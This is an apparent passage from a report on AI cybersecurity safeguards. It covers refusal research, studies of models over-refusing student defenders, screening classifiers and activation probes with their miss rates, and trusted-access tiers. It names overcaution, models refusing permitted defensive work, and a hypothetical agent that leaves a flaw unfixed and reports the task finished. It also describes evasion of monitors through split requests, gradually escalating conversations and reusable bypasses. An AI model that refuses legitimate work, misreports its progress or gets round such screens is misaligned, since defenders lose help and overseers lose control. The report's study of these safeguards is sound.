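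Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model, one to refuse and one with safe completion, that were otherwise the same. They used about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users. Safe completion made answers to dual-use requests safer, and the two versions were about equally safe on clearly malicious requests. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy also compared answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained version's. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%.

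This is good evidence that flat refusals withhold some harmless help. It is weaker evidence about hacking in particular, because the main results combine cybersecurity with other illicit behaviour. In that combined category, the new version also did slightly worse on clearly malicious requests, although the researchers think its extra failures were probably less serious.

A safe completion is most useful when the harmless part of the answer has value by itself. A shop owner can do a lot with an outline of common attacks. A hospital trainer who wants a convincing fake email from a bank gains much less, because advice on running the exercise doesn't replace the email, and a fraudster would want the same email. Coding agents have a similar problem, since there is often no general version of a command that breaks into a computer.

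Some later research improves the reply a user gets when a chatbot refuses, without changing which requests it refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to steer the model towards giving an explanation and a constructive alternative while still withholding the content that a flat refusal would withhold.

### Helping attackers and blocking defenders

A chatbot can err on a security request by helping an attacker or by refusing a defender. Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000 requests about software flaws, 990 from defenders and 10 from attackers. Its developer can train it to be lenient or strict.

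| Illustrative case | Attackers refused (of 10) | Defenders refused (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient model | 6 | 99 |
| Strict model | 9 | 297 |

The strict model refuses three more attackers but also 198 more defenders, or 66 for every attacker. This is worthwhile only if helping one attacker does more than 66 times as much harm as refusing one defender. That may well be true, since a refusal might delay a defender by ten minutes, while a successful attack can close a company for a week. But if the attackers could find the same information elsewhere, such as through a web search, refusing them prevents almost no harm.

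Attackers also differ widely from the average. Linder and colleagues point out that the benefits of helping defenders add up across many users, while a small share of attacks causes most of the harm. A developer might therefore accept many wrong refusals for requests that could help someone disable a hospital, but very few for requests that could at worst help someone deface a website.

Making the model stricter or more lenient always makes one error rarer and the other more common. To reduce both, the model has to get better at telling the two groups apart, by understanding requests better or by having more information. Only more information can help with requests like the bank email, where both groups may type identical words.

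### Refusals in a student defence contest

Developers have mostly tested whether models refuse attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined how often models refuse defenders. The researchers, from the AI company Scale AI, analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. All the students had permission to do this work, so the study counts every refusal as an error. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3, all from 2024.

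Overall the models refused 12.2% of the requests. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rate depended strongly on the wording.

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| With at least one of 11 attack-related words, such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" | 30.5% |
| Without those words | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorisation, such as a mention of the defending team | 21.8% |
| Without a sign of authorisation | 11.6% |
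| With both an attack-related word and a sign of authorisation | 50.0% |

The refusal rate also varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system (closing off ways to attack it), 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software, and none about reading logs. A student who finds an intruder's program on a server needs to know what it does, and would find it hard to ask without using the same terms as an attacker.

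The models appear to refuse a request based on how closely the whole request resembles a harmful one, rather than on a list of forbidden words. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored 0.57 when based only on attack-related words and signs of authorisation, and 0.83 when based on a numerical summary of each request's overall meaning.

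Surprisingly, stating authorisation didn't help, and seemed to make refusals more likely. People might mention their permission mainly when a request looks bad, which would produce this pattern even if the claim had no effect on the models. The researchers therefore resubmitted the requests without the claim, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This supports their view that the claim itself made refusals more likely, but the percentages suggest that only about 130 requests contained one, so the fall amounts to roughly 11 fewer refusals. A model can also answer the same request differently on a second try, and the study doesn't report results for resubmitting the requests with the claim left in. The 50% in the last row of the table appears to represent about five refusals out of ten requests.

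The method of counting refusals is a bigger weakness. A program searched the answers for phrases typical of refusals, including "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malicious software. Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and classed 35% as refusals, whereas the program classed 50%. This implies that about a third of the answers it flagged weren't refusals. Campbell and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper limits. The error could also exaggerate the differences between tasks, since answers about malware are more likely than answers about logs to contain such phrases.

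The study still shows that these models often refused legitimate defenders, probably in part because of the words the defenders used. The exact refusal rates may not apply to the chatbots of late 2026, which have had two more years of safety training.

### How refusals affected RAND's participants

The contest measured refusals only among defenders. In RAND's trial of simulated attacks, about half of the people with AI had at least one request refused. Aguirre and colleagues report that 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups, which is about one in five of everyone with AI, or roughly 16 people. They concluded that refusals made participants less efficient.

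The refusals therefore slowed people down but did not stop them. Delay could still matter for a beginner like the mechanic, because a few refusals on the first evening could offset some of the early encouragement that novices seemed to get from AI. People in a trial have agreed to spend hours on the task, so they may be more persistent than someone acting on a whim. A professional criminal would probably find having to send three follow-ups only a minor nuisance.

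Delays caused by refusals also hurt defenders, possibly more than attackers, because an attacker can try again tomorrow but a student whose server is under attack needs help immediately. Campbell and colleagues worry most about defensive agents that run without supervision, because nobody is there to rephrase a refused request. Such an agent might leave a vulnerability unfixed and report that it has finished. They add that attackers can choose models without refusal restrictions.

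### Judging the request by its content

To reduce both kinds of error, a developer needs a better basis for refusing than whether a request resembles hacking. Linder and colleagues propose rating each request on five properties and ignoring the user's stated purpose. They had experts write harmless, dual-use and malicious requests, then look for pairs that got the same ratings but seemed to deserve different treatment. They revised the properties until the experts found no further obvious pairs.

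In one example, a user asks the model to review a company's DNS settings, which direct visitors and email to the right computers. The user asks for a more secure version, or for a report on the trade-offs if the model can't give a reliable recommendation.

| Property | What it measures | Rating for the DNS request |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to an attack | How much of an attack the model would carry out by doing everything asked | None or almost none |
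| Risk | How likely and how serious the harm would be if the user meant harm | Medium |
| Technical complexity | The expertise in a correct answer | Practitioner, with about 3 to 10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Significant |
| Frequency among legitimate users | How often such people would ask for this | Quite uncommon |

The developer's policy determines which ratings lead to a refusal. Linder and colleagues give three sample policies, two of which allow the DNS request. The strictest allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it refuses the DNS request. Answering would contribute nothing to an attack and could make the company safer, but the policy blocks the request because the subject is sensitive. The researchers offer this policy as an illustration and acknowledge that it would block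 many useful requests.

The complexity of a chatbot's answer affects its uplift, meaning how much it adds to what an attacker can already do. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* explains that complexity describes the capability in the answer, whatever the user's own skill. Refusing achieves little when any beginner's guide covers the same material, and more when the answer would normally take an expert.

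The ratings for contribution also separate requests that a ban on the whole topic would treat alike. Looking for security flaws in one's own software contributes minimally to an attack. Writing code to exploit them contributes meaningfully, and running that code against other people's computers is nearly the whole attack. *CyberDualEval* (2026) tests models in a similar way. It checks whether refusals become more common as the help becomes easier to turn into a weapon, without setting a single correct point at which refusals should start. Under its standards, models should help analyse a flaw and refuse to build the exploit at every level of strictness.

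The five properties are a reasonable way to organise a decision, but nobody has shown that they reduce errors in a working chatbot. Experts made the ratings by hand and sometimes disagreed, especially about how often legitimate users make a request, because each relied on their own work experience. The framework also rates one request at a time, so it can miss an attack split into small requests, as GTG-1002's was.

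### The case for judging by intent

A policy based only on content has to treat the hospital trainer and the fraudster alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. Campbell and colleagues argue that models should analyse intent instead, without simply accepting whatever users say. They want developers to train models on past mistakes with legitimate users and to have the models consider more of the conversation.

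*Paved with True Intents* (2026) found that safety classifiers judged requests better when their training included working out the user's intent. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) provides a test for models that uses sets of three requests for roughly the same task: one harmless, one dual-use and one malicious. A good model should change the amount and kind of help it gives as the apparent intent changes.

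A researcher can state the intent in a test request, but an attacker will usually leave it out or lie about it, as GTG-1002's operators did. Such lies may explain the contest's result on authorisation. If attackers often claim to have permission, a model could learn to associate that claim with attacks.

If attackers claim permission more often than defenders do, the claim justifies some suspicion, but not much. Suppose 1 in 100 people making a certain request is an attacker, and attackers are four times as likely as defenders to claim permission. About 4% of the people who claim permission are then attackers. The other 96% are defenders, and refusing half of them would be excessive.

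Developers can train a chatbot to consider both the content of a request and the rest of the conversation. The content is better evidence of how much damage an answer could do, while the rest of the conversation may show how likely the damage is. A reassuring explanation isn't informative, but an explicit threat is, because hardly anyone falsely claims to be a criminal.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI had a strong reason to improve refusals before releasing Astra, because it was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without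 a person guiding each step.

The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's improvement. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the requests came from other AI models that were instructed to get past earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to do badly. But half of the requests came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, so the improvement is probably real. About one request in 12 still got through, though OpenAI ran the test without its other safeguards and the requests were much harder to refuse than ordinary ones.

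People can get round refusals in any current model, and OpenAI expects that some ways of doing so will always exist. An attacker needs only one success. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a method that fails once will often fail again, but a persistent attacker may still succeed against a model that refuses most single requests.

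Astra became much harder to trick, but it did not become safer in every setting. On a separate set of cybersecurity conversations taken from ordinary ChatGPT use, its average safety score was slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.970 compared with 0.983). It scored higher than Sol on the most realistic tests of agents (0.997 compared with 0.985).

OpenAI also says that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessors and adds fewer needless warnings. If so, the model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, since simply refusing more requests would have produced more wrong refusals. This result covers all subjects together. In biology, the share of harmless requests that Astra handled without a wrong refusal fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. The cybersecurity scores measure only safety, so a model that refused everything would presumably do very well on them.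 OpenAI similarly says that GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may owe some of its high scores for resisting tricks to a tendency to refuse legitimate requests too.

OpenAI deliberately set strict limits on the advanced security work that the public version of Astra will do. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that this version can review code and repair flaws but refuses to write a proof of concept, which demonstrates that a flaw can be exploited. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed only 2.4% of these requests for users without special access. Refusing them hinders defenders, who use proofs of concept to decide which repairs are urgent, but attackers benefit from proofs of concept too. On one group of 27 tasks in *CyberDualEval*, a model from DeepSeek built working exploits for 15 without a proof of concept and 26 with one. OpenAI acknowledged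 before the launch that its safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wants and would sometimes stop legitimate defensive work.

OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter line, which it can switch on for accounts it considers higher risk. Under this setting, the model refuses most of the dual-use requests that it would normally allow. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 requests from flagged accounts come from attackers, instead of 10. With the same error rates as in the earlier example, the stricter line stops 60 more attackers than the lenient one and blocks 160 more defenders. That is fewer than three extra defenders blocked for each extra attacker stopped, compared with 66 before. The ratio improves because OpenAI is using some information about who sent the requests, even though the model judges requests no more accurately. How much defenders gain in practice depends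 on how accurately OpenAI flags accounts, and an attacker who opens a new account may start with a clean record.

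## How do providers monitor use and act on abuse?

Providers judge which accounts are high risk mainly by monitoring how people use them. Automated screens check a conversation as it happens, and people may review the account later. Suppose the mechanic who lost his job tells a coding agent to find a way into the garage's booking system. Even if the model complies, the screens may block its answer, and he may lose his account.

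### From a fast screen to a blocked answer

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes how the company screens conversations with the models it released in July. A fast classifier checks whether a message is about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. It sorts by topic, so it would flag both the mechanic's request and a question from the firm that maintains the booking system. A slower model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, then compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if it falls into a high-risk category.

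For riskier uses, two of the three GPT-5.6 models also have classifiers that monitor the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to recognise patterns in these numbers that tend to accompany harmful content. If OpenAI's version detects such a pattern while the model is answering, the system pauses the answer while a separate check examines the text, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue.

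Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has to calculate anyway. Anthropic has developed a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. This adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23% for an earlier version. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the new system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38%. In more than 1,700 hours of trying to get past it, no tester found a single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight target questions.

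Those questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few people ask about at work. Cybersecurity requests are harder to screen because attackers' requests look like defenders', and somewhat like ordinary programming. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for detecting cyber misuse at Google DeepMind and compared them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to do the same job.

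| Test material | Type of error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programming requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless conversations about security | Wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short requests for help with an attack | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations that gradually become malicious | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |

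The probe did about as well as the language model overall, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using the probe for clear cases and the language model for the other 8% or so seemed to work better than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide. Google has since added probes of this kind to Gemini. The error rates come from test collections, some of them synthetic, so they may differ in real use.

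Kramár and colleagues also decided how suspicious a request must look before the probe flags it. They treated a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a harmless security question. They gave false alarms on ordinary requests so much weight because real attacks are very rare.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate screen flags mostly harmless conversations when malicious ones are rare. For example, a provider might have 100 million conversations, 1,000 of them malicious. Its fast screen catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A slower check then examines the flagged conversations, catching 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones.

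| Illustrative case | Malicious | Harmless | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the fast screen | 950 | about 100,000 | about 1% |
| Still flagged after the slower check | about 900 | about 1,000 | about 47% |

The fast screen wrongly flags only one in a thousand harmless conversations, but there are so many harmless conversations that 99% of its flags are false. The slower check removes almost all the false flags and wrongly clears only about 50 malicious conversations. It also makes human review practical. At ten minutes per conversation, one person would need about nine years to review the fast screen's 101,000 flags, but about eight weeks to review the 1,900 that remain after the slower check.

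The calculation assumes that the two checks make independent errors, meaning that the slower check is no more likely to get a conversation wrong if the fast screen also got it wrong. Google's results suggest that the errors are related, because the probe and the language model were both wrong far more often about harmless security questions than about ordinary programming.

If half of the 100,000 false flags came from people doing legitimate security work, and the slower check wrongly flagged 14% of those instead of 1%, about 7,500 harmless conversations would still be flagged. Only about one in nine flags would be correct, and nearly all the wrongly flagged people would be security workers.

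OpenAI publishes only some of the figures needed to do this calculation for its own system. On a deliberately difficult set of cybersecurity cases, the screens for GPT-5.6 caught 80.6% of the high-risk activity. They caught 74.9% when OpenAI counted only users' messages and 79.8% when it counted only the model's answers. These figures are hard to interpret because the system card gives no false-alarm rate, and a screen that flagged everything would catch 100%. OpenAI also says that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. Some of that increase is probably harmless work, since OpenAI warns in the same passage that the safeguards may inconvenience innocent users.

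### Mild responses to weak evidence

A provider can respond to weak evidence with something milder than a ban, since banning everyone the fast screen flags would be unfair. Early in 2026, OpenAI rerouted suspicious coding-agent requests to an older model that was less capable at cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. With GPT-5.6, it lets users retry blocked requests on a weaker model. Someone who only wanted a bug fixed may hardly notice the difference.

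*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. The company calls these a safety margin, because someone who gets round the classifiers may then reach only these harmless tasks and not the dangerous ones. When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, the user got a notice and an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic figures reported by CSO, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Even 1% would be ten times the false-alarm rate in the example above, and would affect a million sessions in every 100 million.

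Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, stealing credentials | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known defenders |
| Low-risk dual-use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
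| Benign | Fixing known flaws, reading logs, security awareness training | Allow, apart from mistakes |

A larger safety margin blocks more innocent work, as Anthropic found in June 2026. Amazon researchers had found a technique that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. The company then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more routine programming.

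Anthropic says every other model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the new classifier did very little to hinder attackers in that case, and it inconvenienced ordinary programmers. The classifier may still have been worthwhile if the technique would have worked on more dangerous tasks, though Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities.

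### What a pattern adds

A user's history can reveal a purpose that no single message shows, as with the series of requests about the bank email, so OpenAI uses automated systems to look for patterns across conversations. In its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI judges risk by the whole operation because a user can combine permissible steps from several sessions, accounts and products into a harmful one.

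Counting flags is a simple way to use a pattern. For example, a provider might investigate an account only if at least three of its last ten conversations were flagged. This example assumes that the provider's screen has roughly the error rates of Google's probe, that all ten of an attacker's conversations are malicious, and that errors are independent.

| User | Chance of a flag in one conversation | Chance of at least three flags in ten |
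|---|---|---|
| Attacker | 74% | over 99% |
| Security worker | 11.5% | about 10% |
| Anyone else | 0.7% | about 1 in 25,000 |

A provider might have ten million users, of whom 100 are attackers and 100,000 are security workers. If it investigated everyone with a flag in a single conversation, it would look at about 69,000 ordinary users, 11,500 security workers and 74 attackers. With the three-flag rule, it would look at about 400 ordinary users, 9,800 security workers and nearly all the attackers.

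The rule helps the general public greatly but helps security workers much less, and security workers would make up about 96% of the innocent people under investigation. Some of them would fare even worse than this suggests, because a screen's errors about the same person won't be independent. If it wrongly flags a malware analyst's work once, it will probably flag similar work again.

Looking for patterns across exchanges also helps because an attack takes many steps. OpenAI expects serious misuse of an agent to need dozens or hundreds of exchanges, and the screens could catch any of them. Even if they caught only one risky exchange in ten, an attacker would have a 12% chance of getting through 20 unnoticed.

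A screen's errors may not be independent, because a method that fools it once may keep working. The UK's AI Security Institute found broadly reusable ways past GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing before the launch, often within hours. Some of them let an agent carry out long tasks. The testers had information that real attackers wouldn't have, including the screen's reasoning, and OpenAI worked to block each method they reported. The institute expected further testing to find similar methods.

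Astra did better in September. Four private testing companies found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, although OpenAI found some in its own searches and then had to fix them.

### Losing access

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, customers who use its most capable cybersecurity models through the programming interface may temporarily lose access to a model if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. Their requests then return an error while OpenAI reviews the activity. OpenAI doesn't publish the thresholds, which would tell attackers how much they could do before losing access. The limit lasts seven days, but customers who think it is a mistake can ask support to lift it sooner.

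Who loses access depends on how the customer has set up its service. Suppose one of the travel company's 50,000 travellers tries to use its booking assistant for hacking. If the company gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each traveller, OpenAI can cut off that person alone, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, OpenAI may cut off the whole company, and all its travellers would lose the assistant.

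For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual suspicious requests, sometimes in the middle of an answer. It can still limit these customers' access when they pass a threshold, so it presumably keeps some count of flags without keeping the flagged content.

When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI runs more automated checks and sometimes has a person review it. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for trusted access, withdraw the riskiest abilities, or suspend or ban the account. Repeated attempts to combine exploits can count against a user even if each request is dual-use.

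Anthropic's investigators review suspicious activity and ban the accounts involved. The company uses the findings to improve its policies, products and classifiers.

### Banned users who return

A ban closes an account but doesn't stop the person from opening another. Its effect depends on how quickly the provider notices the new account and how hard an account is to replace. For example, an attacker who needs one day to replace an account loses one day in 21 if the provider takes 20 days to notice it, but one day in two if the provider takes one day.

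The group that used Claude against Vietnamese targets for nine months lost very little time to enforcement, whatever happened afterwards. Detecting the group sooner would have mattered far more than a stricter ban.

Bans probably work best against people like the mechanic, who may not bother to open another account. A professional will treat a lost account as a business expense, or use a stolen one so the ban falls on its owner. But people who return often reuse their old methods. If investigators have used those methods to improve the classifiers, the provider may catch the new account sooner than it caught the old one.

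The travel company has the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI can block one traveller's identifier, but if the company lets anyone register with a new email address, the traveller can return within minutes with a new identifier. The company would then have to notice, or OpenAI's own screening would have to flag the traveller again.

### Privacy

This monitoring requires the provider to screen everyone's conversations and sometimes to have people read them. In the illustrative case with two checks, reviewers would open about 1,000 harmless conversations to find 900 malicious ones. Some of the harmless ones might contain medical worries or a company's unreleased code, so opening them is a real intrusion. With the fast screen alone, reviewers would have to open 100 times as many harmless conversations.

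A provider could intrude less by keeping a count of flags instead of the conversations. It could still apply a three-flag rule, but nobody could later check whether the flags were right, so a wrongly flagged customer would have trouble proving the mistake. OpenAI has met a related difficulty with a system that stops Astra when the agent seems to be acting outside its user's instructions. Because of its privacy commitments, the company can't always explain in detail why the system stopped a conversation.

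Security workers who want fewer blocks may have to accept more monitoring. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives approved professionals wider access, requires customers to let the company retain their data. By default, people also review automated flags. Anthropic makes an exception for organisations already exempt from retention for its strongest models.

In October 2026, Amazon's cloud service Bedrock didn't yet support human review of flags, so Anthropic admitted Bedrock customers to the programme only if they had an exemption. Customers without one couldn't join through Bedrock, even if they were willing to be monitored.

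### Wrongly blocked customers

Soon after Fable 5 came out in June 2026, security researchers found its classifiers restricting their work. SC Media reported that Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, wrote that "It rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including a request to read a blog post. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine incident response and forensics work to a weaker model.

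These are first impressions from two experts, so we can't calculate an error rate from them. But they fit Google's test results, in which harmless security questions set off the probe about ten times as often as ordinary programming did. They also fit Google's priorities for the probe, since it tolerated false alarms on security questions to avoid them elsewhere.

Some legitimate work is blocked by design. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 include penetration testing among the things to block, although a penetration tester with a signed contract is doing legitimate work. Other cases are less clear. In July, Anthropic listed taking malicious software apart to see how it works as benign, but by October it was warning users of its public models that the classifiers might interrupt malware analysis.

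Appeals can take too long for urgent security work. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* gives no deadline for support to reply, and the limit lasts only a week, so it could end before a reply arrives. Anthropic directs blocked professionals to its verification programme and aims to answer applications within seven business days. That wait may be fine for a researcher with a long project, but a hospital with an intruder in its network needs an answer the same day.

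OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that it planned to replace most account-level checks on its coding agent with checks on individual requests. A wrongly flagged user would then have one answer blocked instead of their account restricted. OpenAI still limits accounts for more serious patterns. It calls these limits "a coarse tool" that will catch some valuable defensive work, so it has expanded trusted access.

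## Can identity checks separate defenders from attackers?

Trusted access gives a provider evidence that it can't get from a conversation. A security worker proves who they are and what they do, and the provider relaxes some restrictions for that person's approved work. The hospital trainer who wants a convincing fake email from a bank could show a passport, proof of employment and perhaps a professional certificate. The fraudster can type the same request and excuse, but would have to forge or steal those documents.

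How much an identity check helps depends on who passes it. Suppose a provider gets 10,000 requests about software flaws, 9,900 from defenders and 100 from attackers. As in the earlier example, a strict model refuses 90% of attackers' requests and 30% of defenders', while a lenient one refuses 60% and 10%, respectively. The provider uses the lenient model for people who have passed the check and the strict model for everyone else.

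| Illustrative case | Defenders' requests refused | Attackers' requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Strict model for everyone | 2,970 | 90 |
| Lenient model for everyone | 990 | 60 |
| Check that 80% of defenders and 10% of attackers pass | 1,386 | 87 |
| Check that 20% of defenders and 10% of attackers pass | 2,574 | 87 |

If 80% of defenders pass the check, they get 1,584 fewer refusals than with the strict model, and only three more of the attackers' requests get through. If 20% pass, defenders get 396 fewer refusals, while the same three extra attacker requests get through. A scheme that leaves out most defenders is therefore poor security as well as unfair.

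### OpenAI's scheme, February to August 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot, started on 5 February, in which verified users would face fewer obstacles and researchers who needed more access could ask to join an invite-only programme. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for defensive teams. It still prohibited stealing data, creating malicious software and testing systems without permission.

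OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels the scheme had by 7 May. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with its ordinary safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with less sensitive classifiers, for work such as analysing malicious software and checking software fixes. A small group that protected critical infrastructure could try GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helped with authorised penetration testing. OpenAI trained this model mainly to be more willing to help, and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

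OpenAI compared the levels using a request to demonstrate a publicly known flaw, then a request to try the demonstration on a live system.

| Request | Ordinary GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 with trusted access | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrate the flaw | Refused or partly answered | Carried out | Not shown |
| Try it on a live system | Not shown | Partly answered | Carried out |

In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), Daybreak Blue removed the separate screens that block cybersecurity answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest general model that summer. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for specialised security work. OpenAI tested how often each completed advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack.

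| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI built the test from work that it reserves for Red, which is why Blue looks almost useless here. The small gap between 1.5% and 2.0% shows that removing the screens hardly matters for these requests, because the model's own training makes it refuse. For one sample request, GPT-5.6-Cyber did what the user asked and the other three refused.

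The percentages measure willingness to help, not the quality of the help. In another of OpenAI's tests, which scored models on finding flaws and writing them up, GPT-5.6-Cyber did slightly worse than the general model. OpenAI thinks GPT-5.6-Cyber's reports were sometimes too short.

The checks also became stricter. From June, individuals using the most permissive models had to turn on stronger sign-in protection. According to OpenAI's current help page, individuals applying for Blue must be at least 18, pay for a plan, verify their identity and register a hardware security key, a small device needed to sign in. They can no longer sign in to these accounts with a password, and someone who loses every key may lose the account.

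Passing these checks doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also considers the intended work, the risk and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Red requires a separate approval with stronger verification, and individuals can't apply for it. Approved users still get the ordinary safeguards until they or their software switch Daybreak on. They may use it only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and OpenAI monitors what they do.

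### The Critical rating

On 7 August, three days before it announced Blue and Red, OpenAI warned that its next model might be much more dangerous. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which makes a model "Critical" under the company's safety rules:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
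- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from a general goal alone.

OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than "High" for cybersecurity. It delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release to strengthen the safeguards, and on 1 September confirmed that the model was "Critical". In expert-led tests, OpenAI found that Astra could combine unknown flaws in a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

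Two days later, OpenAI released Astra to the public with exploit creation blocked. Trusted users in Daybreak would get the more advanced functions later, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

The Critical rating makes mistakes in identity checks more serious. An attacker who got into the scheme in May gained a version of a publicly available model that refused fewer requests, while one who gets full use of Astra gains a model that can break into hardened systems by itself. Wrongly rejecting a defender also matters more, because the defender goes without a better tool for finding the same flaws before attackers do.

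OpenAI has opened Astra to defenders more slowly than it suggested. In September it said that a group of testers would get advanced access first and Daybreak Blue would follow. According to its help page, this access is still limited to Red, and OpenAI is working on Blue. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have the same limit. An independent researcher who has passed every check and bought a hardware key therefore gets the same Astra as the mechanic, and has extra access only to older or less capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

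In November OpenAI added another access level above Red. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a specialised model that the company also rates Critical, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The model developed working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Only some Red customers can use it, after further identity and security checks, and OpenAI monitors them more closely. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model outperforms Astra on most security tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. The top level therefore now offers greater ability as well as fewer refusals.

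### Anthropic's tiers and Google's partners

Anthropic started two separate programmes in April 2026. Project Glasswing gave organisations that secure critical software access to Claude Mythos, and they then found a very large number of flaws. The original Cyber Verification Program was free for other security professionals and relaxed safeguards only on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Before October, only some verified American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, according to the Korean summary *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

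Anthropic merged the two on 6 October (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The new programme has three tiers, and Anthropic asks for more evidence at each higher tier.

| Tier | Approved work | Who can apply | What they must show | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity, and a description of the work | No default limit |
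| Red Team | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Organisations | A record in security testing, such as an accreditation | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Testing systems such as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks | Organisations | Authority to test such systems, and work that the Red Team tier can't support | Up to 25 |

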